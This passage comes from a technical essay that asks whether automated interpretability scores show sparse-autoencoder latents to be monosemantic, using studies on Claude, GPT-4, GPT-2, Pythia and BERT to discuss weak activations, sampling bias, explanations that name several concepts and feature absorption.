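Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well an explanation fitted the text on which a latent fired, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Randomly chosen latents scored higher on this scale than neurons in the previous layer. They looked more closely at four latents chosen for their clear interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and collected about 1,000 activations of each. The strong activations all fitted the explanation well, and the weak ones fitted less well.

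This rating covers only text on which a latent fires, so it doesn't measure how much relevant text the latent misses. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring sensitivity because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each one.

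At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues were more doubtful about simulation scores. Their "stop" example showed that an overly broad explanation can score well, and they thought this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Measuring it with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so they used a cheaper method that explains a latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. For a text on which the latent fires, the program finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more, then checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced with wildcards.

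Gao and colleagues then measured each explanation's recall, the share of the latent's firings that it predicts, and its precision, the share of its predictions that are correct. If the explanation is treated as the concept, these are the latent's specificity and sensitivity, respectively. One latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. In GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at a time were generally easier to explain. The method can express only simple patterns, so a monosemantic latent may also score low. Even so, they concluded that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

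### Why the case is persuasive

Several results support the argument. A human annotator and a language model both scored latents higher than neurons, on models ranging from one layer to a commercial system. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random seed and matched each latent to the most similar one from the other model. The median correlation between matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Another model would be unlikely to yield such similar latents if they were an arbitrary way of dividing up the first model's activations.

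Some latents also have the effects their explanations suggest. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The simple hypothesis that the model represents many concepts as directions, and that the SAE finds them, explains all of this.

### Five premises

To get from high scores to this hypothesis, one has to assume five things:

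1. The scored examples represent everything that the latent responds to.
2. An explanation that predicts the latent well names one concept, and the whole of it.
3. The average over the sampled latents holds for the dictionary.
4. Scores this high would be unlikely if the language model had learned nothing.
5. Scores this high would be unlikely if the SAE had not learned its own directions.

The argument assumes that the examples used for scoring are representative of a latent's activations. If a latent fires strongly on Hebrew and weakly on recipe titles, an explanation that mentions only Hebrew will score well on a test made up of strong activations and random text, because the random text will rarely contain a recipe title that activates the latent. One could refute the premise by collecting the activations that the sample left out, most of them weak, and showing that for many latents they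 are unrelated to the explanation. Bricken and colleagues made the premise more plausible by sampling from the whole range of activations. It is less plausible for Cunningham and colleagues, who gave their explainer only five of a latent's 20 most strongly activating fragments.

The premise that a latent with a high-scoring explanation fires on one concept, and on all of its occurrences, can fail in two ways. First, an explanation may score well even though it lists several unrelated things. A possible example is the highest-scoring of the five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list, which is explained as the number 5, with weaker activations for personal names and some nouns. Second, the explanation may name a single concept while the latent fires on only some of its occurrences, which a test with easy negatives won't reveal. Finding either problem in a large share of high-scoring latents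 would refute the premise.

Researchers use several tests of monosemanticity. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller components. A unit can pass one and fail another. A high automated score is mainly evidence that a latent has a usable short description, but the premise assumes it also establishes that the latent fires on a coherent set of inputs.

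A random sample of 100 latents can be large enough to estimate what share of a million-latent dictionary is monosemantic. If 80 of the 100 were monosemantic, the share in the whole dictionary would probably be between 71 and 87 per cent. A small sample is much worse for finding rare kinds of latent, since a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the dictionary has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample.

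The sample also has to come from the whole dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so their average describes only the more active latents. The premise is false if the latents left out of such samples, or latents too few to affect the average, behave differently and make up a substantial part of what the SAE does. An average over latents gives each latent the same weight however often it fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents with an L0 of 100, fifty latents that each fire on a fifth of all tokens would account for a tenth of all activations but would barely affect the average score.

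**A model that has learned nothing.** Nobody doubts that Claude 3 Sonnet has learned something. The doubt is whether the scores depend on it, because latents might get good explanations just by picking up patterns in the text that would pass through any network, trained or not. Suppose that a latent is equally likely to reflect something the model has learned or only a pattern in the text, and that 90 per cent of latents of the first kind get a high score. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a high-scoring latent reflects something learned:

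$$P(\text{learned}\mid\text{high score}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + q \times 0.5}$$

Suppose half of all latents are monosemantic and 90 per cent of those score highly. If 5 per cent of the other latents also score highly, a high score raises the probability that a latent is monosemantic from 50 to 95 per cent. If 80 per cent of them do, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. Even very high scores are weak evidence if an untrained model would produce similar ones.

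An SAE trained on a model with random weights gives an estimate of *q*, and the premise fails if its latents score about as well as those from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues (2023) included a control of this kind, with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the question on Pythia models of many sizes and reported the result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

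A similar control keeps part of the SAE, such as its decoder directions, at random starting values and trains only the rest. The premise fails if the resulting latents score about as well as those of a fully trained SAE. Random directions scored low in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, which is some evidence for the premise. However, those directions weren't part of an autoencoder, so training had not adjusted when each one fired. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of learning the directions from the benefit of learning when each should fire.

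### The weaker and the stronger conclusion

Researchers have drawn two conclusions from these results. The weaker one is that SAE latents are easier to describe than neurons. The stronger one is that latents are the features the model itself uses to represent concepts.

The weaker conclusion requires far fewer assumptions. It compares two sets of units, so a fault in the score that affects both equally doesn't matter. Both sets still need fair samples of text and units, but an explanation doesn't have to name a single concept, since a latent that responds to two things is still easier to describe than a neuron that responds to ten. It also doesn't matter whether an untrained model would have given similar latents. The comparison can still be unfair if a scoring method suits rare units better than common ones, as the weighted scores of Bricken and colleagues show. But the blind human ratings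 also support the weaker conclusion, and the gap between their medians of 0 and 12 is large. The conclusion is well supported for the models and layers in these studies, apart from the last layers of Pythia-70M.

Calling the latents monosemantic is a stronger claim than a comparison because it describes each latent. It needs the premises about representative examples, single concepts and the sample of latents. The still stronger conclusion that the latents are units of the model needs all five premises, and even those are not enough. The "blue square" latent that Leask and colleagues imagined would satisfy all five, although the network in their example represents blue and square separately. Showing that a latent is a unit of the model also requires evidence that the model uses it as one, which a score based on the text that activates the latent can't provide.

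Neither Anthropic paper claims to establish the stronger conclusion. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they take the similarity between their two transformers as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for testing whether their latents capture the model's computations. According to the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, ranking latents by how interpretable their activations look already assumes monosemanticity. That assumption goes beyond superposition and the idea that models represent concepts as directions.

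Some uses of SAEs need only the weaker conclusion. For browsing what a model responds to, latents are better than neurons even if many latents are imperfect. The stronger conclusion matters for what Cunningham and colleagues call enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. That would require the latents to be the model's own units and to leave out nothing important. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. When Gao and colleagues did the same in GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent dictionary, the quality of its predictions fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

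## Latents that respond to other things at weaker activations

A high score shows that a latent is monosemantic only if the scored examples represent everything the latent responds to. Researchers usually identify a latent's concept from its strongest activations, which are unrepresentative if the weaker ones are about something else. A 2021 experiment on neurons shows that the strongest activations can look convincing even when they are unrepresentative.

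### The song-title neuron

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from Google. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. For randomly selected neurons, they read the ten sentences in each dataset that gave the highest values.

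The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In a collection of online novels, they showed characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found.

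Many other neurons behaved in the same way. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, appearing in 82 per cent of their sets.

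Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a simple classifier can tell them apart, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One reported 27 patterns in 30 sets, and another reported 23 in 40.

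The experiment compared datasets, but its results also show differences in activation level. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in two datasets overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more weakly than every top-ten sentence from the other. Merging the two datasets would have removed the pattern in the weaker sentences from the top ten.

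An SAE latent should be more likely than a BERT neuron to be monosemantic. The latent is off for most text, whereas a BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, and the latent's direction is trained to make activations sparse. Whether this is enough depends on what latents respond to when they fire weakly.

### Arabic script and DNA

Bricken and colleagues could measure exactly how often a latent that responds to Arabic script fires on other text, because a computer can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25 per cent when the latent is barely active and 98 per cent when its activation is above 5.

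So the label "Arabic script" is wrong for three-quarters of the weakest firings. But 25 per cent is about 190 times the share of Arabic in ordinary text, so even the weakest firings are strongly related to the label. There is also some evidence that the other weak firings aren't an important second meaning, because the most similar latent from the second transformer, which started from a different random seed, is more specific to Arabic in the weakest range. If such models needed a single unit for both Arabic and something else, both latents would probably respond to both things.

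Bricken and colleagues also found that removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, both where the latent was highly active and where it was about half as active. This is good evidence for the middle of the range, but half strength is well above the weakest activations.

Weak activations can look less specific than they are, as they did for the DNA latent. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At weaker activations, Bricken and colleagues' DNA-detecting program often disagreed with the latent, but in nearly all these cases the program was wrong. The latent also fired on the punctuation just before the DNA in "5'-TCT", and removing the latent made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The label was slightly too narrow, since the latent responds both to DNA and to signs that DNA is about to begin.

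A latent for Hebrew is a less favourable case. It fires weakly on things that are related to the label but fall outside it, especially other languages with their own scripts. Bricken and colleagues picked all these latents because they were easy to check, so a typical latent may be less specific.

### Ratings at different strengths

To study more typical latents, Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. Their annotator judged whether the examples in each interval fitted the overall hypothesis about the latent. Examples from the higher intervals fitted better than those from the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues accept that this may be a sign that their latents are "not quite right".

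Sampling evenly from these intervals is much better than looking only at the top activations, but it still heavily overrepresents strong ones. Suppose a latent's activations fall off exponentially, with an average of one-tenth of the maximum. The lowest of the 11 intervals then contains about 60 per cent of firings but supplies only 9 per cent of the examples, while the top five contain about 0.4 per cent of firings and supply 45 per cent of the examples. Because the median rating of 12 out of 14 describes a typical interval, a typical firing could be much less clear.

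Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the activations of four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fitted their labels, and weaker activations again fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones were also on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

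These examples all relate to the labels, but many of the weak firings do not. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median firing of the Golden Gate Bridge latent falls in the range that Claude rated as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that fits only the extreme case. The demonstration in which Claude described itself as the bridge doesn't answer this objection, because it set the latent to ten times its maximum, which tested only strong activations.

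If the median firing of a latent chosen for its clarity is unrelated to its label, the assumption that strong examples represent the rest is seriously doubtful. The critic suggests an easy remedy, which is for Anthropic's public browser of latents to state what fraction of the firings each displayed interval contains.

### Measurements by decile

A fairer way to cover the range is to sort a latent's activations by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did this for autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each test, an evaluator saw four excerpts from one decile of a latent's activations and one excerpt that did not activate the latent, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

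People were right 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent in the highest activation deciles. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75 per cent in the lower deciles. So weak activations often have a recognisable meaning, and for the most interpretable latents they are nearly as coherent as strong ones.

This doesn't show that a latent fires weakly on the same things it fires strongly on, because the four excerpts always came from the same decile. A latent that fired strongly on Hebrew and weakly on recipe titles could get a perfect score. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second test in which the latent fired in all five excerpts, but one came from a different decile. If a latent stands for a single concept that is either present or absent, excerpts from different deciles should look alike and accuracy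 should be close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

With four excerpts from the highest activation decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51 per cent of the time. When the odd one out was a strong excerpt among weak ones, it was right about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

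It was easier to spot a weak excerpt among strong ones than a strong excerpt among weak ones, probably because the strongest excerpts resemble each other closely, while the weak ones are too varied for anything to stand out. Strong and weak examples could also differ for a monosemantic latent if its activation measured the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, but then the two tasks should be about equally easy.

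The effect is modest, since Llama failed about half the time even with the two most distant deciles. Either a few latents with completely different weak activations or a mild difference in most latents could produce this result. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it covers one small model.

### How much the weak firings count

A made-up latent shows how far the strong activations can mislead. Suppose that it fires 1,000 times. In 100 cases the activation is strong, averaging 8, and 95 per cent of these are on the labelled concept. In the other 900 cases the activation is weak, averaging 1, and only 30 per cent are on the concept. Anyone who reads the top examples will conclude that the latent is almost perfectly specific. Over all firings, its specificity is

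$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 900 \times 0.30}{1000} = 36.5\%$$

One could reply that a strong firing should count for more. Weighting each firing by its activation gives

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 \times 8 + 900 \times 0.30 \times 1}{100 \times 8 + 900 \times 1} = \frac{1030}{1700} \approx 61\%$$

This is better, but the weak firings still supply 900 of the 1,700 units of activation, or 53 per cent. Their share may be smaller in real latents. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text.

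The right figure depends on what the latent is used for. If an alarm goes off whenever the latent fires, the unweighted 36.5 per cent is the right one, because nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If the question is what the latent contributes to the model's output, weighting makes sense, and both Anthropic papers defend weak activations for this reason.

### Whether strong activations matter most to the output

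Bricken and colleagues have a good argument that stronger activations matter more in the one-layer transformer. A latent's effect on the scores of the output tokens is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step, so an activation of 8 changes those scores about eight times as much as an activation of 1.

In a deeper model, later layers can respond to the latent in more complicated ways. A layer might react sharply when an activation passes a low threshold and barely respond to further increases. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations probably still matter more, because deep models also contain many roughly linear paths to the output. They say this must hold for small enough activations, where any smooth response is close to linear, but that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. Templeton and colleagues still rely on the claim that strong activations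 matter more for Claude 3 Sonnet, and are reassured by the high specificity of those activations.

Even if a strong firing always has a larger effect than a weak one, the many weak firings could matter more in total, depending on how the effect grows with the activation. In the made-up example, weighting by activation gives a specificity of 61 per cent. If the effect grew with the square of the activation, the figure would be 87 per cent. If weak and strong firings had the same effect, it would be 36.5 per cent again. Without measurements of the effect at each strength, we can't tell how much the weak firings matter.

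A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* agrees that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but adds that it does harm them. Later layers may also combine latents. If a later latent adds up the Golden Gate Bridge latent and one for positive sentiment, someone who understands only the strong activations of the bridge latent won't understand the later latent when its input from the bridge latent is weak. The commenter also suggests that the weak activations of several latents might together represent something important, such as deception, that none of their labels mentions.

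The same commenter cites an experiment that counts against this last possibility. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to errors in code. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output a faulty program would have given without its error. Changing one latent was enough, so the information about the error probably wasn't spread over the weak activations of many others. But setting a latent to such a negative value does much more than switch it off, and could have overridden other sources of the same information.

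### Noise, a tilted direction or an explanation that is too narrow

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loss of specificity at weak activations:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent how confident it is that a concept is present.
- The latent may respond most strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones.
- The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly.
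- Features whose directions overlap may interfere with each other in the language model itself.
- The explanation may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up mainly in weak activations.

If interference causes a latent's weak activations, many other features would each add a small amount of noise to its input, and occasionally the sum would be large enough to make it fire. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a sum should roughly follow a bell curve, whereas a real feature should produce rare, large activations. In line with this, latents with more skewed activation distributions tended to have higher automated scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

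The autoencoder might also have learned a direction slightly different from the feature's. Bricken and colleagues say that a latent "at a slight angle" to the ideal direction could behave inconsistently at low activations. Suppose a latent's direction is tilted 20 degrees from its intended feature towards a second, unrelated feature at right angles to the first. When only the first feature is present, at strength 10, the latent's input is 10 × cos 20°, or about 9.4. When only the second is present at that strength, the input is 10 × sin 20°, or about 3.4. If the latent subtracts 1 before firing, its activations are 8.4 and 2.4. If the second feature is nine times as common as the first, nine-tenths of the latent's firings will be weak and unrelated to its label, although every strong firing will match it.

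If weak firings are noise from many sources, they should have little in common. If the latent's direction is tilted, they should fall on a second recognisable topic. If the latent responds weakly to related examples, they should resemble the strong firings. Paulo and Belrose found above-chance accuracy in the lowest deciles, which is evidence against pure noise. The Golden Gate Bridge latent activates weakly on other bridges and monuments, and an apostrophe latent studied by Cunningham and colleagues had weaker activations mostly on other punctuation. Both suggest graded responses to related things. But the bridge latent's median firing is irrelevant to the bridge, which suggests that noise or a tilted direction also plays a part.

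Several of these explanations are compatible with language models having clean features, because they attribute the weak activations to the autoencoder or the label. But they don't justify assuming that strong examples are representative. A latent that fires on unrelated text because its direction is tilted is still not monosemantic. Only a label that is too narrow would leave the latent itself monosemantic, and that explanation requires a new label that also fits the weak activations.

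The apostrophe latent also shows why SAE latents still look better than individual dimensions of the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the dimension that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes make up a large share of that dimension's strongest activations but very little of its activity at middle and low levels, where it represents other things. The latent changes less, shifting from apostrophes to other punctuation as its activation weakens. One chosen example proves little about a whole dictionary, but it is consistent with Claude's ratings of randomly chosen latents as more specific than neurons.

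### Cutting off the weak firings

If weak activations are mostly noise, one could remove them. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make weak activations more specific without increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error much. JumpReLU autoencoders build such a threshold into each latent. The critic who objected to the Golden Gate Bridge label goes further and suggests ignoring activations below about half a latent's maximum when interpreting it.

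Removing all the weak firings of the made-up latent would raise its specificity from 36.5 to 95 per cent. But it would also remove 270 of the 365 firings that were on the concept, so the latent would miss many more of the concept's occurrences. It would remove more than half of the latent's total activation too, which the autoencoder may need to reconstruct the model's activations. The small increase in reconstruction error is therefore the important part of Templeton and colleagues' finding, because it suggests that the firings they removed contributed little to the reconstruction.

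It also matters whether researchers remove weak activations from the autoencoder itself or only from the evaluation. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates latents using only activations above a threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer interpretable latents of better quality. For each token that activates a latent, the evaluation then keeps the two contexts with the highest activations. This is a reasonable way to find clear latents, but the autoencoder still produces the weak activations when it runs, so the result can't show that they are harmless.

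Limiting the number of active latents doesn't solve the problem either. The autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose tested keep only the 32 largest activations on each token, but their latents were still harder to interpret in the lower activation deciles. Because the limit applies to each token, a latent's weak activation is kept if it is among the 32 largest on that token. A separate threshold for each latent might work better.

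### Tests on random text

Cunningham and colleagues anticipated the objection that strong activations make the test too easy, because they stand out from the near-zero activations in random text. In addition to their main scores on mixed text, they calculated scores on random fragments alone, using the same explanations, which GPT-4 had written from strong activations. These scores were considerably lower, but SAE latents still scored higher than the other kinds of direction, especially in the early layers.

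The result is good evidence against the view that latents beat neurons only because of the choice of test text. It is much weaker evidence that a latent's strong activations are representative of the rest. The scores fell, as one would expect if explanations written from the top examples often failed at weaker activations.

A low score on random fragments could also come from a small sample, because a handful of fragments will seldom contain a strong activation. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to lower the scores even of good explanations, and to penalise SAE latents more than the denser alternatives. They would have needed far more than the 640 tokens they used for each latent to tell whether a low score came from a bad explanation or a small sample.

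### How sampling changes the scores

The made-up latent can also show how much the choice of examples matters for a detection score. Suppose that the explanation names the concept correctly and the scorer makes no mistakes. It says yes to every positive example that contains the concept, and no to all the negatives, none of which contain it. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the score depends only on which firings supply the positives:

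| Positives in the test | Share on the concept | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firings only | 95% | 97.5% |
| Half strong, half weak | 62.5% | 81% |
| In proportion to all firings | 36.5% | 68% |

Each row uses the same latent, explanation and scorer. A score of 97.5 per cent would look like strong evidence that the latent is monosemantic, while 68 per cent would look mediocre. Only the last row describes how the latent typically fires.

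Paulo and colleagues used the last method, with ten test excerpts from each decile, and found a median detection score of about 0.74. If the scorer had made no mistakes on the negatives, this would mean that it recognised only 48 per cent of the excerpts on which the latent fired. If it had wrongly accepted a tenth of the negatives, the figure would be 58 per cent. Some of the missed excerpts must be due to poor explanations or a poor scorer, so these figures don't measure specificity directly. But they are consistent with many weak firings having nothing to do with the explanation.

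Explanations written from examples across the whole activation range had median scores only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than explanations written from the top examples. The gain could be small because the top examples already describe most latents well, or because the weaker examples are too mixed for any short explanation to cover. Paulo and colleagues saw signs of the second problem, since explanations written from all the deciles were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. A broad explanation can also raise a score by listing several things, which would solve the sampling problem but weaken the claim that the latent stands for one concept.

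Researchers still don't agree on how to sample activating examples. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretability, used 20 examples per latent, drawn from across the range of activation strengths. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) gave their explainers only the ten sentences with the highest activations. Scores from the two procedures aren't comparable, and only those from the first provide much evidence about weak activations.

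Sampling from deciles also requires enough firings to divide into ten groups. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the latents in each layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, and 15 per cent never fired. A decile of such a latent contains at most 20 firings. On a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, the shares fell to 15 and 1 per cent, so a latent that looks almost inactive on one corpus may fire much more often on another.

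Even a perfect sample of every activation strength represents only the corpus it came from. Sampling by decile therefore doesn't remove the need to test interpretations on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. For example, sampling more of neuron 221's activations on the Quora questions would not have turned up the briefcases and walkie-talkies that activated it in the novels.

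## Explanations that score well but name several concepts or part of one

Even a test that covers every level of activation measures only how accurately an explanation describes a latent. Inferring from a high score that the latent is monosemantic also assumes that an accurate explanation names one concept and that the latent fires on all of that concept's occurrences, and either assumption can be false.

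### Explanations that list several concepts

A latent might fire on legal terms in 60 per cent of its activations and on cooking verbs in the other 40 per cent. A detection test might use 50 positives in those proportions and 50 negatives that contain neither. A scorer that makes no mistakes would classify 80 of the 100 excerpts correctly using the explanation "legal terms", and all 100 using "legal terms or cooking verbs". The longer explanation deserves the higher score because it is more accurate, but it describes a polysemantic latent.

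Limiting explanations to a single phrase doesn't solve the problem, because "specialist vocabulary" covers both topics and would also score 100 per cent unless the negatives included something like medical terms. Explanations in ordinary language are often this loose. Huang, Geiger and colleagues report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons contain the words "related to". One of them is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza ingredients or all Italian food.

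Some researchers have therefore written several explanations for each unit and compared them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations and sort them by meaning into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group. If the five descriptions are similar, the unit is probably monosemantic. Nearly all the descriptions of one neuron mentioned units of time. The descriptions of another, which OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

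To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated text about each one and measured how well the unit's activation separated that text from ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanation. Much of this gap comes from picking the best of five, since even descriptions taken at random from other neurons reached 0.65 when scored this way. The average over all five descriptions is a fairer comparison. It was 0.65, so the extra descriptions are roughly as accurate as the single explanation, and they cover more kinds of text.

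SAE latents did not gain from having several descriptions. The best of five descriptions scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma, while a method that writes one description per latent scored 0.57 and 0.58. The five descriptions of a Gemma latent were more alike than those of any other model's units. This could mean that the latents are monosemantic, but because the scores are so close to chance, it may only mean that all five descriptions were vague. The paper's AUROC formula also gives no credit for ties, which could lower the scores of latents that do not activate on either kind of text.

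*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue, splits it into single conditions and groups the similar ones. It found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 concepts per neuron in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers depend on how finely the method groups the conditions, and an explainer that must keep every cue will tend to produce more conditions.

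In the same experiment, explanations for one layer of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.66 on average, although the average neuron had 2.5 of them. Several explanations of one neuron can therefore each score fairly well on the kind of text they describe. Liu and colleagues studied only neurons, and the PRISM results for latents are too weak to settle much, so it is still unclear how many high-scoring latents need several explanations.

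### Explanations that name a concept the latent mostly misses

An explanation can also name a single concept that is much broader than what the latent detects. For example, "the word *stop*" was too broad for the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If a concept occurs on 10,000 of a million tokens, and a latent fires on 2,000 of those and on nothing else, the latent detects the concept with 100 per cent specificity and 20 per cent sensitivity.

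Now use the name of the concept as the explanation, and test it on 50 tokens where the latent fires and 50 random tokens where it doesn't. A perfect scorer gets all the positives right. The latent is silent on 998,000 tokens, of which 8,000 carry the concept, so the expected number of errors among the negatives is

$$50 \times \frac{8{,}000}{998{,}000} \approx 0.4$$

The expected accuracy is about 99.6 per cent, and there is a 67 per cent chance that the test contains no errors. Adding more random negatives hardly helps because the concept is rare, and even a test on all million tokens would give an accuracy of 99.2 per cent. If the 50 negatives came only from occurrences of the concept that the latent misses, the accuracy would be 50 per cent.

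Whether this latent is monosemantic depends on what the 2,000 tokens have in common. If they all come from newspaper headlines, for example, the latent would represent a narrower concept, and a narrower explanation would fit it perfectly. If nothing distinguishes them from the other 8,000, no short explanation can predict when the latent fires. The broad explanation scores 99.6 per cent in both cases.

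### GPT-4's best explanations of neurons

Huang and colleagues tested how often explanations with high scores have these faults. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers checked these sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid and removed the rest. They tested whether the neuron fired on the listed words and phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation.

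On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their explanations (sensitivity), but only 50 per cent of the phrases they fired on fitted those explanations (specificity). Huang and colleagues call these measures precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one test sentence, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

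The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so some of the low specificity probably comes from weak activations, which often fall outside a unit's label. But the neurons weren't firing on everything, since the F1 score, which combines the two measures, fell from 0.56 to 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. Among the 300 neurons, all with GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), though such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

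Huang and colleagues show that tests on random text can easily miss such errors. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", only the five random excerpts in OpenAI's ten-excerpt test could reveal the error. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons with these explanations affect what GPT-2 XL does. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. They replaced a neuron's value with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now output 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting units and naming a country's capital. In each test, they changed a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose explanations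 for the concept scored highest.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens. Changing a single neuron was not enough to change the model's behaviour on any task tested. The test is therefore harsh on explanations of single neurons, since even a perfect explanation would describe a neuron that can't control the output alone. But groups chosen by correlation had large effects, so the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

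All these results are about neurons, which are expected to be more polysemantic than SAE latents, so we can't infer from the error rates how often explanations of latents are wrong. But the test has the same weakness for latents, because Cunningham and colleagues scored them on a similar mixture of strongly activating and random text.

### Why sparse autoencoders learn latents with gaps

The training objective can cause a latent to miss part of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It explains why the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

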